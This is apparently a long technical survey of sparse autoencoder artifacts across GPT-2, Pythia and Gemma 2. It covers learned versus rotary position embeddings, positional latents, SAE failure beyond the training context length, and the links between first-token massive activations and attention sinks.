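# Architecture and tokenizer artifacts in sparse autoencoder features across GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma

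## What differs between GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and what does a sparse autoencoder see of it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something the language model uses, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations.

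The entries of the dictionary are its latents. Many papers call them "features", but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) usefully distinguishes a latent, which an SAE learned, from a feature, which is a property of the language model. The two do not always match. Some latents track a token's position in the text. Others fire on one fragment of a word, which exists only because of how the tokenizer splits text. An artifact is a latent or a measured result that comes from one model's architecture or tokenizer, the SAE's training recipe or the measurement, and not from general language processing.

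Much of the early evidence about SAEs comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, chose it because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively, though he conceded that it is not a very capable model. Researchers can check whether findings from GPT-2 small hold in two later model families. EleutherAI built the suite in *Pythia* (2023) for research, with the same data order and architecture across sizes. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) is closer to current practice. The three differ in ways that affect their activations.

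### From text to activations

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary item has a learned vector, its embedding. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2 the MLP works on a stream that already contains the attention output. In Pythia both parts start from the same stream $x$, and the block adds their outputs together:

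$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}_1(x)) + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}_2(x))$$

Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one, and a higher score means more attention. The score needs some information about word order, and the models supply it differently. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds it to the token embedding before the first block:

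$$x_t = E[w_t] + P[t]$$

Here $E[w_t]$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$ and $P[t]$ is the vector for the position. This is an absolute position embedding. Pythia and Gemma 2 have no such vectors. They rotate the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ by angles proportional to $m$ and $n$, and the score becomes

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

Rotary position embeddings act inside attention, where, for a given query and key, only the distance between the tokens matters. They add no position vector to the residual stream. A rotary model can still build up information about position, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A positional latent, one whose activation depends largely on the token's position, is therefore not necessarily specific to GPT-2.

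| | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 layers, width 768 | 12 layers, width 768 (160M model) | 26 layers, width 2,304 (2B model) |
| Position scheme | Learned absolute embeddings | Rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | Rotary, on all of each head's dimensions |
| Tokenizer and vocabulary | Byte-level byte-pair encoding; 50,257 | Byte-level byte-pair encoding; 50,304 embedding rows (160M model) | SentencePiece; about 256,000 |
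| Normalisation | LayerNorm before each sublayer | LayerNorm before each sublayer | RMSNorm before and after each sublayer |
| Query and key biases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input and output embeddings | Tied | Untied | Tied |
| Embedding scaling | None | None | Multiplied by the square root of the width (48 in the 2B model) |
| Attention and MLP | Sequential | Parallel | Sequential |
| BOS token in training | No | No | Yes |

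LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Adding the same constant to every coordinate therefore has no effect on any sublayer in GPT-2 or Pythia, but an SAE on the raw residual stream still has to reconstruct that constant.

GPT-2's query bias $b_q$ adds the term $b_q^\top W_k y$ to the attention score for a key, where $y$ is the normalised vector at the earlier token and $W_k$ is the key matrix. This term does not depend on the current token, so a head can favour a particular kind of token whatever the query. Gemma 2 has no such term. The biases may therefore explain differences in how the models treat the first token.

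A BOS token is a special token placed at the beginning of a sequence. The GPT-2 entry in that row is partly an inference, since OpenAI did not publish the training code. GPT-2 has an end-of-text token that separates documents, but by default neither its tokenizer nor Pythia's adds anything before a text. Gemma's tokenizer adds a BOS token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, left it out of some runs to measure its effect.

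### What the SAE computes

An SAE takes its activations from one hook point, an exact place in the model such as the residual stream after block 12. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), used to compute its activation, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to that activation. The vector $f(x)$ holds the latents' activations, most of which are zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, with an added penalty or constraint to keep $f(x)$ sparse. SAE designs differ mainly in this penalty or constraint and in the activation function $\sigma$.

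The SAEs of 2023 used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, $\lambda\|f(x)\|_1$, on the sum of the activations. The penalty switches latents off, but it also makes every active latent too weak, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent with a decoder direction of length one and a true strength of $a$, the SAE minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. If the latent is active, the minimum lies at $f = a - \lambda/2$.

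Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided it with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest. TopK needs no L1 penalty, and the number of active latents, called L0, is $k$. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. During training, a latent's activation then depends on which other tokens are in the batch. At inference, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, the average of the smallest positive activation that survived in each batch.

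JumpReLU has thresholds from the start. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, below which the activation is zero and above which it passes unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

A count has no useful gradient because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually leaves it unchanged. Training therefore used straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient.

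For example, suppose three latents have values 5, 4 and 3 on one token and 2, 0.5 and 0.1 on another. ReLU keeps all six. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK with the same average budget keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 1. The latent with value 0.5 therefore counts as active under ReLU and TopK but not under BatchTopK or JumpReLU, even though the language model's computation is the same in all four cases.

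The designs share one property that matters more for artifacts than the choice between them. The loss is squared error, so large components of the activation dominate it whether or not they are interesting. If a position vector or an enormous first-token activation makes up much of the variance, the SAE will spend latents on it. The usual score works the same way. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

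$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE can earn a good FVU by getting one dominant direction right.

### The public dictionaries

Most researchers download SAEs rather than train their own, and much of the evidence on these three families comes from a handful of public sets. Gao and colleagues released their GPT-2 SAEs through OpenAI. The Pythia set is EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-160m-32k*. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope in 2024 and its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a year later. The successor covers Gemma 3 and not Gemma 2.

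| | Bloom | Gao and colleagues | EleutherAI | Lieberum and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) |
| Hook point | Residual stream before each block | Five per layer, including the residual stream after the MLP | MLP outputs, according to the model card | Attention heads, MLP outputs, residual stream after the MLP | The same three as in Gemma Scope |
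| Width (latents) | 24,576 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 32,768 | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Activation function | ReLU with L1 | TopK | TopK, k = 32 | JumpReLU with L0 penalty | JumpReLU with quadratic L0 penalty |
| Context length (tokens) | 128 | 64 | 2,049 | 1,024 | 1,024 in evaluation |
| Input normalisation | None reported | Each token centred and scaled to length one | None reported | One fixed scale factor per SAE | One fixed scale factor per SAE |
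| Special tokens | No exclusion reported | First position kept, but with less weight | No exclusion reported | BOS, end-of-sequence and padding left out | BOS, end-of-sequence and padding left out |

Layer numbers are one of a few things in this table that are easy to misread. Bloom's hook point is before the block and OpenAI's residual hook point is after it, so "layer 9" in the Bloom set and "layer 8" in the OpenAI set refer to the same place in GPT-2. Matching the two sets by layer number therefore compares activations that are one block apart.

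It is unclear which activations the Pythia sparse autoencoders were trained on. The model card lists MLP outputs, but EleutherAI filed the configuration under a plain layer name, and its training code uses the residual stream by default. Before interpreting the latents, anyone comparing this set with a residual-stream dictionary should check which activations the Pythia set reconstructs accurately.

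Context length determines what share of an SAE's training tokens come from the first position. That share is 1.6% with OpenAI's 64-token contexts and 0.05% with EleutherAI's 2,049-token contexts, so any oddities of first tokens are about thirty times more common in OpenAI's training data. GPT-2 also has 1,024 position vectors, and training an SAE on 64-token contexts leaves out the last 960 of them.

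Normalising activations by a fixed factor preserves their relative sizes across tokens, whereas scaling each token's activation vector to length one removes the differences in size. Gao and colleagues use the second method and believe a main effect is to reduce the weight of the first position, where activations in most layers of GPT-2 small are otherwise more than ten times as large as elsewhere.

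### Four places an artifact can come from

The clearest example of an architectural cause is the first SAE in the Bloom set. Neuronpedia lists the hook point of *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* as the input to block 0, where the residual stream contains only the token embedding plus the position embedding, $E[w_t] + P[t]$. The same token at positions 3 and 90 therefore gives two different vectors, and the SAE has to reconstruct both. In Pythia or Gemma 2, the two vectors would be identical at this hook point, so any positional latent in this SAE would be a result of GPT-2's design.

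Tokenizers leave a different kind of trace. One of the layer-2 latents that Bloom displays fires on "c" where the tokenizer has split a word beginning with that letter. The latent is real in the sense that GPT-2 has to process a stray "c". But it would have nothing to fire on if the tokenizer kept those words whole, and Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large as GPT-2's. The number of such latents in a dictionary also depends on the layer.

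The way a sparse autoencoder is trained can determine whether it contains a given class of latents. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire too often, and an aggressive version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Other sets of SAEs do contain these dense latents. Because the penalty would remove them regardless, their absence from such a dictionary is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks whatever dense latents represent in other models.

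Finally, the measured error can change with context length even when the model and the SAE stay the same. Delisle and Tan evaluated one of the released Pythia-160M dictionaries on 100,000 tokens of text. The FVU was 0.024 with the text in 128-token chunks and 0.119, about five times higher, with 2,049-token contexts. The difference comes from the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. The SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, and PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in the short chunks but 33% in the long contexts. Once they removed PC1 from the calculation, the error was 0.194 in the short chunks and slightly lower, 0.178, in the long contexts.

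If a count found more positional latents in the Bloom set for GPT-2 than in Gemma Scope, the difference would have at least four possible causes, which more careful counting could not separate. The most obvious is GPT-2's learned position vectors. The tokenizers also differ, which changes how many words fit into a given context. The GPT-2 SAEs use ReLU with L1 on 128-token contexts, while the Gemma ones use JumpReLU on 1,024-token contexts. If each count uses its own set's context length, "depends on position" means something different in the two cases. The training text differs as well. The Bloom set used OpenWebText, and Gemma Scope used the kind of text that went into Google's first *Gemma* (2024) models.

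Comparisons of first-token latents are even worse. Gao and colleagues found a latent for the first position in every layer 8 GPT-2 dictionary they inspected. Gemma Scope is very unlikely to contain a latent for the BOS token, because Lieberum and colleagues removed that token from the training data.

A better design trains the same kind of SAE on every model. Delisle and Tan did this for ten models, including GPT-2, four Pythias and two Gemmas. They used TopK with $k = 64$, a dictionary four times the model's width, and five million tokens of Wikipedia text in pieces of at most 128 tokens. This controls for most differences in recipe and measurement, but they kept each tokenizer's default special tokens, so Gemma's activations include a BOS token and GPT-2's do not.

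Pythia-160M is a useful comparison with GPT-2 small because it has the same depth and width, a vocabulary of nearly the same size, LayerNorm, attention biases and no BOS token. The main differences are Pythia's rotary position embeddings, parallel blocks, untied embeddings and training data. These are far fewer than the differences between GPT-2 and Gemma, but still too many to attribute a difference in features to rotary embeddings alone.

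The strongest evidence comes from changing one thing in a single model. When Delisle and Tan removed the BOS token from Gemma-2-2B's input, PC1's share of the variance fell from 77% to 9% on the same text, split into pieces of at most 128 tokens.

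## Which positional latents come from GPT-2's learned position embeddings, and which also appear in rotary models?

The effect of GPT-2's position vectors is clearest at the input to block 0, where no layer has computed anything yet.

### Position at the input to GPT-2's first block

Every activation at this hook point is $E[w] + P[t]$. Suppose that token and position are independent, which is roughly true if the text chunks start at arbitrary places. The variance of the activations is then the sum of a token part $V_E$ and a position part $V_P$. If none of an SAE's latents respond to position, the best it can output is $E[w] + \bar{P}$, with the average position vector $\bar{P}$ stored in the decoder bias. Its error is then the whole of the position part:

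$$\text{FVU} \geq \frac{V_P}{V_E + V_P}$$

The SAE can only get below this floor with latents whose activations change with position. A separate latent for every combination of token and position would take 6.4 million for the first 128 positions alone, and the SAE in the Bloom set has 24,576. The SAE needs far fewer if some latents represent tokens, others represent positions, and the two are added together, as GPT-2 does with its token and position embeddings.

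In July 2024, two researchers ran every possible input through the block 0 SAE. They formed these inputs by adding each of GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors to each of its 1,024 position vectors, which gives about 51 million activations. They expected each latent to depend on the token or on the position, but not on both.

To find the positional latents, they averaged each latent's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position and took the highest of these averages. For latent $i$ with activation $f_i(w, t)$, the position score is

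$$s_i = \max_t \; \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} f_i(w, t)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $t$ runs over the 128 positions in the SAE's training contexts. The scores dropped off quickly. Only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, had high ones. Each of these was active over a band of neighbouring positions, on more or less any token. For a given token, the typical pattern was a few latents that fired wherever the token stood, plus some weaker ones that came and went with position.

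The score is a little crude, because a latent can score high without depending on position. A latent that fires with strength 1 on every token at positions 10 to 12 has a score of 1, but so does one that fires with strength 2 on half the vocabulary at every position. A better measure would be the share of a latent's variance that position explains, which is 100% for the first latent and zero for the second. The problem is probably minor here, since the researchers also plotted the high-scoring latents and saw the bands directly.

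The SAE has about 50 positional latents rather than 128 because neighbouring position vectors in GPT-2 are very similar. One decoder direction can therefore cover several positions, and the SAE can approximate the positions in between by mixing two latents whose bands overlap. The sparsity penalty also discourages several near-identical latents from firing together. The researchers predicted that a wider SAE would divide the positions more finely. If so, the positional latents exist because of GPT-2's architecture, but their number depends on the SAE.

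### What happens after position 128

Bloom trained these SAEs on contexts of 128 tokens, so the block 0 SAE's training data did not include the other 896 position vectors. Its reconstruction error at those positions is so large that a random vector of similar length would do better.

Part of this is unsurprising, as the decoder has no directions for position vectors that were absent from its training data. But the encoder goes wrong too. Before the ReLU, latent $i$ has the value

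$$a_i(w, t) = e_i \cdot E[w] + e_i \cdot P[t] + b_i$$

where $e_i$ is its encoder direction and $b_i$ collects the bias terms. Training pushes this value below zero for tokens that the latent should ignore, but only at positions 0 to 127. Nothing constrains $e_i \cdot P[t]$ at later positions. Say the token and bias terms add up to −0.5 for some irrelevant token, and the position term stays between −0.2 and 0.2 during training. The latent is silent. If the position term reaches 0.8 at position 600, the latent fires with strength 0.3 on a token that has nothing to do with it.

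The researchers saw both kinds of false activation. Positional latents for bands within the first 128 positions fired again much later in the context, so the SAE's output represented a late token as an early one. Token latents were stable up to the end of the training context and then became noisy. One latent that normally fires on arrows such as "->" also fired on the word fragment "leep" when the fragment appeared late enough. Someone reading that latent's strongest examples in long texts might conclude that it represents two unrelated things, but it fires on "leep" only because the training context was short.

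This failure has two causes, both necessary. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, and the SAE's training data left out most of them. Training on full 1,024-token contexts would have removed the gap. The researchers thought a small amount of fine-tuning on longer contexts might be enough, but did not try it.

It is less clear how far this explains the deeper layers. An earlier test ran the Bloom SAEs on 100,000 tokens of web text in 1,024-token contexts. Both the error and the number of active latents generally rose sharply after position 128. The SAEs for roughly layers 1 to 4 were the worst, while the last one did not degrade until about position 200. However, activations in the later layers are around ten times as large as those at the input to block 0, so the original position vector can only be a small part of what these SAEs reconstruct. It is unlikely to account for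 all of the error, since GPT-2 also computes new information from position, and an encoder can fail on that too.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) provides some causal evidence that position matters throughout GPT-2 small. Its author trained TopK SAEs on all 12 layers and plotted the average latent activation against token position. The average rose and fell twice over the context in most layers, and four times in layers 1 to 3. GPT-2's position vectors lie roughly along a helix with about two turns, which would produce this kind of pattern. The oscillation vanished when the position vectors were set to zero or shuffled. Both changes also made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, so they are not clean interventions, and an average over all latents cannot show how many of them are positional. Still, the position vectors seem the most likely source of such a regular oscillation.

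### Why rotary models start without position

A rotary embedding treats the coordinates of a query or key as pairs and rotates each pair in its own plane. Write $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$. Undoing a rotation by $a$ and then rotating by $b$ is the same as rotating by $b - a$, so $R(a)^\top R(b) = R(b - a)$. For a query pair $q$ at position $m$ and a key pair $k$ at position $n$, with rotation speed $\theta$, this gives

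$$(R(m\theta)\, q)^\top (R(n\theta)\, k) = q^\top R((n - m)\theta)\, k = |q|\,|k| \cos(\alpha + (n - m)\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before the rotations. Each pair has its own speed, but adding the pairs up still leaves only the distance. A query at position 60 and a key at position 50 get the same score as the same query and key at positions 1,060 and 1,050.

Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the unrotated dimensions of such a model add an ordinary dot product to the attention score. This dot product matches content regardless of the tokens' positions or the distance between them.

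Pythia and Gemma 2 don't add a position vector to the residual stream, so each vocabulary item has only one possible activation at the input to block 0. For a given token, no latent at this hook point can vary with position, however the SAE was trained. GPT-2 has one possible activation there for each combination of token and position, or 51 million in all.

A latent there can still correlate with position, because some tokens are more common in some places. The extreme case is Gemma's BOS token, which always comes first, so a single-token latent for it would look exactly like a first-position latent. This is one reason to compare the same token at different positions and not just plot activations on ordinary text.

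### How position comes back in later layers

The derivation above holds for a given query and key. If the residual stream depends on position, the queries and keys do too, and the scores can as well. Position information can enter the residual stream through the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that the causal mask makes token order matter even without position encodings, because the order determines which tokens each token can attend to. With neither the mask nor position encodings, shuffling the other tokens in a text does not change the output at a given token.

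The simplest example is a head that gives equal attention to everything it can see. At the $n$th token, counting from one, each visible token gets a share of $1/n$. Now suppose that the first token is a BOS token whose value vector (the information that attention copies) is $u$, and that all other tokens have no component in that direction. The head then writes $u/n$ to the residual stream:

| Token number | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 101 |
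|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first token | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

In principle, the size of this component is enough to recover the position exactly. It differs by 0.5 between the first and second tokens, but by only 0.0001 between the 100th and 101st, which other signals could easily obscure.

Pythia was trained without a BOS token, so its first token looks like any other when it enters the model. But the first token's attention output is just its own value vector, while a uniform head at the $n$th token outputs the average of $n$ value vectors. If these vectors are roughly independent, the variance of their average falls as $1/n$. Later layers could use this as a signal of position, though it is a noisier one.

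Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP in block 0 reads the token embedding and not the attention output. Its output therefore cannot depend on position. An SAE on that output should have no positional latents, except any that track position because certain tokens tend to appear at certain positions. In Gemma 2, the MLP comes after attention, so position can affect the MLP's output even in the first block.

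*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proved that the first layer of a causal transformer can, with suitable weights, recover absolute position without any position encoding. The proof doesn't show that training finds those weights. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) objects that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but which reveals little about networks of practical size.

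Experiments support a more modest version of this claim. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on data in which certain positions mattered more. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the models could learn a bias towards the beginning of the sequence but not towards the end. Models with rotary or sinusoidal encodings learned both. The mask therefore seems to provide a strong signal of where the text begins and not much more, as the $1/n$ example would suggest. A full position code should have let the models learn either bias.

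Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the effect in three families of rotary models: Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They first predicted each head's attention scores from distance alone, with a separate free value for every distance. They then added the absolute positions of the two tokens and recorded how much more of the variance the prediction explained. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain depended heavily on where the query stood:

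| Query position (from 0) | 0–4 | 5–11 | 12–24 | 25–49 | 200–255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variance explained | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

Absolute position therefore matters a good deal for the first few tokens and hardly at all after a few dozen. Typical opening words do not explain this, because random tokens gave about the same average in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

Ruscio and colleagues explain the decline through the softmax, which divides each exponentiated score by the sum over all visible tokens. If scores depend only on distance, through some function $f$, that sum at position $i$ is

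$$Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}$$

With uniform attention, the denominator $Z_i$ grows by the same amount at every token. If attention halves with each step back, so that $e^{f(d)} = 2^{-d}$, then $Z_i$ goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and reaches 1.999 at position 10. After that, it carries practically no information about position, so a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens can mark only the beginning of a text.

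Removing the mask left 35% of the average effect in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper attributes the lost part to the softmax denominator and the remainder to position information in the residual stream. That division is debatable because the regression uses scores from before the softmax, which the same head's denominator cannot affect. The mask must therefore have influenced those scores through what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so both parts of the effect could matter for an SAE.

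Some of the remainder comes from the BOS token. The first token can attend only to itself, so a fixed BOS token has the same activation in every text, and later tokens can attend to it as a fixed reference point. Replacing the BOS embedding cut the remainder by 40% for the first five positions. The rest was hard to localize. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the direction that best predicted position reduced the effect by only 3%, compared with 17% from switching off 52 random heads. If position is that spread out, an SAE may not represent it with a few clean latents, and a search for positional latents could understate how much positional information a rotary model represents. None of these models is a Pythia or Gemma model, though they use the same causal mask and rotary formula.

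### Position latents in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 has latents that track position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for them among the dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2B model. They ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected each residual-stream activation onto each latent's decoder direction. They then computed the rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the beginning of the input. A latent counted as a position latent if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

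The researchers found latents that track position within a sentence, within a paragraph and in the whole context. The first two kinds are prominent before layer 10, while the third occurs throughout the model. In layer 5, for example, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, latent 8680 to the beginnings of paragraphs and latent 697 to position in the context. Latent 8680 did not react when they inserted extra newlines for formatting, so it seems to respond to real paragraph breaks rather than newline characters.

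The sentence and paragraph latents don't obviously need absolute position. Rotary attention makes the distance to the last full stop directly available, and that distance helps predict the next one, since a full stop is more likely after twenty words than after two. The context latents are closer to what GPT-2's position vectors provide, but in a rotary model they probably come from the causal mask and the BOS token. Sun and colleagues did not test this by intervening on either.

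The categories are only approximate. A rank correlation of 0.4 means that position accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks, so some of these latents may respond mostly to other things. Full stops and newlines often occur together, which makes the sentence and paragraph groups hard to separate. The correlations also describe the decoder direction, not the latent's activation, which is zero below its threshold. The researchers chose this measure to find out whether the direction carries position at all, but a latent could pass the test without its activations following position closely.

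The positional latents in these results are a different kind from the 50 or so in GPT-2, and neither search would have found the other's. A GPT-2 latent for a band of five positions fires on about 4% of tokens in a 128-token context, too few to count as dense. Its activation rises and then falls, so a latent that peaks in the middle of the context has a rank correlation with position of around zero. The GPT-2 search would have missed the other kind because it covered only the input to block 0, which contains no sentence or paragraph information.

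The search in Gemma 2 shows that rotary models have directions that change gradually with position, but it cannot show whether they also have narrow bands in deeper layers.

In rotary models, latents that fire only in a narrow band of positions are probably rare far from the beginning of a text, where the $1/n$ signal barely differs between neighbouring positions. Running the position-score method on Gemma 2 or Pythia, with the same token at many positions, would show whether this is true. GPT-2 small also has broader dense latents for early and late positions, so rotary models are not the only ones that track position gradually.

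### Do SAEs on rotary models cope with longer contexts?

The two researchers who documented the failure in GPT-2 said, without giving figures, that SAEs on Pythia did not seem to have the same problem. This is plausible, since a rotary model has no unseen position vectors to add to the residual stream.

Delisle and Tan's evaluation of a Pythia-160M SAE looks like the obvious test, and it also included an intermediate length of 512 tokens. The last column is the content FVU, which leaves out PC1:

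| Context length (tokens) | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The ordinary FVU rises only because PC1's share of the variance shrinks, so the rise doesn't contradict the remark. It is close to the content FVU multiplied by the share of variance outside PC1. At 512 tokens, for instance, $0.334 \times 0.189 = 0.063$. The content FVU shows no sign of the breakdown seen in GPT-2.

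These figures do not test extrapolation, so they leave the 2024 remark untested. The SAE's 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ match EleutherAI's Pythia set, whose model card gives a training context of 2,049 tokens. If it is the same SAE, no context in the table is longer than its training contexts. The Bloom SAEs also work well within their training length.

*Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs for the rotary model Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024-token contexts and evaluated them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, eight times as long. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. The long documents came from a different collection, so some of the increase may be due to the text and not its length. Even so, the decline was mild, whereas GPT-2's block 0 SAE failed soon after the end of its training context.

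SAE error in a rotary model varies with position even within the training length. Lieberum and colleagues measured it for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and found that it started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. It was then almost flat after about 100 tokens for the attention SAEs, while for the MLP SAEs it peaked at around the tenth token and declined slowly. They suggest that attention benefits from a longer context while MLPs mostly process local patterns. The large changes come at the beginning of the text, so training an SAE on 1,024 positions already covers most of the variation.

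Llama Scope differs from the Bloom set in model size, SAE design and training length, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of rotary embeddings. Neuronpedia's *1-RES-SM* would allow a closer comparison. It is a ReLU SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M with 128-token contexts, the same length as Bloom's. If rotary embeddings protect an SAE, then running this one on 1,024-token contexts and plotting the content FVU at each position should show no jump at position 128.

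## Why does the first token carry huge activations, and does the cause differ between the three models?

In GPT-2, a few coordinates of the residual stream grow far larger at the first token of a text than any other values there, and later tokens direct much of their attention to that token, whatever it is. Pythia and Gemma 2 also have tokens like this, but not always at the first position, and most of the explanation for GPT-2 cannot apply to them.

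### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these large values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They define a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output for a short sentence qualified.

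These values hardly depend on the text, but LLaMA2-7B can't work without them. Setting them to zero left the model unable to predict text, whereas replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts changed perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by at most 0.02 on three datasets.

A token with massive activations is usually also an attention sink, meaning that it receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token has information useful to that head. The first token is a convenient place for them because every later token can attend to it.

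Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations and attention sinks arise together in Llama and Qwen models, which use rotary embeddings. Because of the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector. In these models, that function turns almost any first token's vector towards one direction $s$. More than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first, and they rarely did so elsewhere.

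An early MLP then amplifies whatever points along $s$. The MLPs in these models multiply two projections of their input $h$, and for a few output coordinates $k$ the result is roughly

$$\text{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda_k$. Doubling the component along $s$ therefore quadruples the output. The coordinates share the same $s$, which is why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. Later blocks add little to them, so the values stay in the residual stream until one of the last blocks cancels them.

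The huge activations affect attention through the normalisation before each attention layer. Take a vector of 768 coordinates in which one is 3,000 and the rest are around 1. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is about 108, so the large coordinate becomes 27.7 and the others about 0.01. This removes almost all the information specific to the token, so two different first tokens end up with almost the same normalised vector and hence almost the same key. A head can then learn queries that match this key in any text.

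Full stops and newlines can also develop huge activations for a similar reason. A first token can attend only to itself, and in the early layers some full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves, so their situation is nearly the same.

### Does either need the other?

To find out, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio below is the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token.

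| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a squashing function on each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss computed only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
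| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Large activations and attention sinks each seem able to occur without the other. A second normalisation made the largest activation seven times smaller and left the sinks almost unchanged. Training only on late positions removed most of the sinks, but the activations grew. The evidence that sinks can occur without large activations is slightly weakened because the maximums of 520 and 153 are still above the 2024 threshold of 100. However, a variant that normalised the input only for queries and keys lowered the maximum to 92 and still had a sink ratio of 42%.

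*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., May 2025) introduces a gate that multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current activation. The head can then suppress its output without sending its attention to a useless token. With this gate, both sinks and massive activations largely disappear. Gates that were constant or depended only on position left the sink ratio above 40%. This supports the view that sinks form because heads have no other way to suppress their output.

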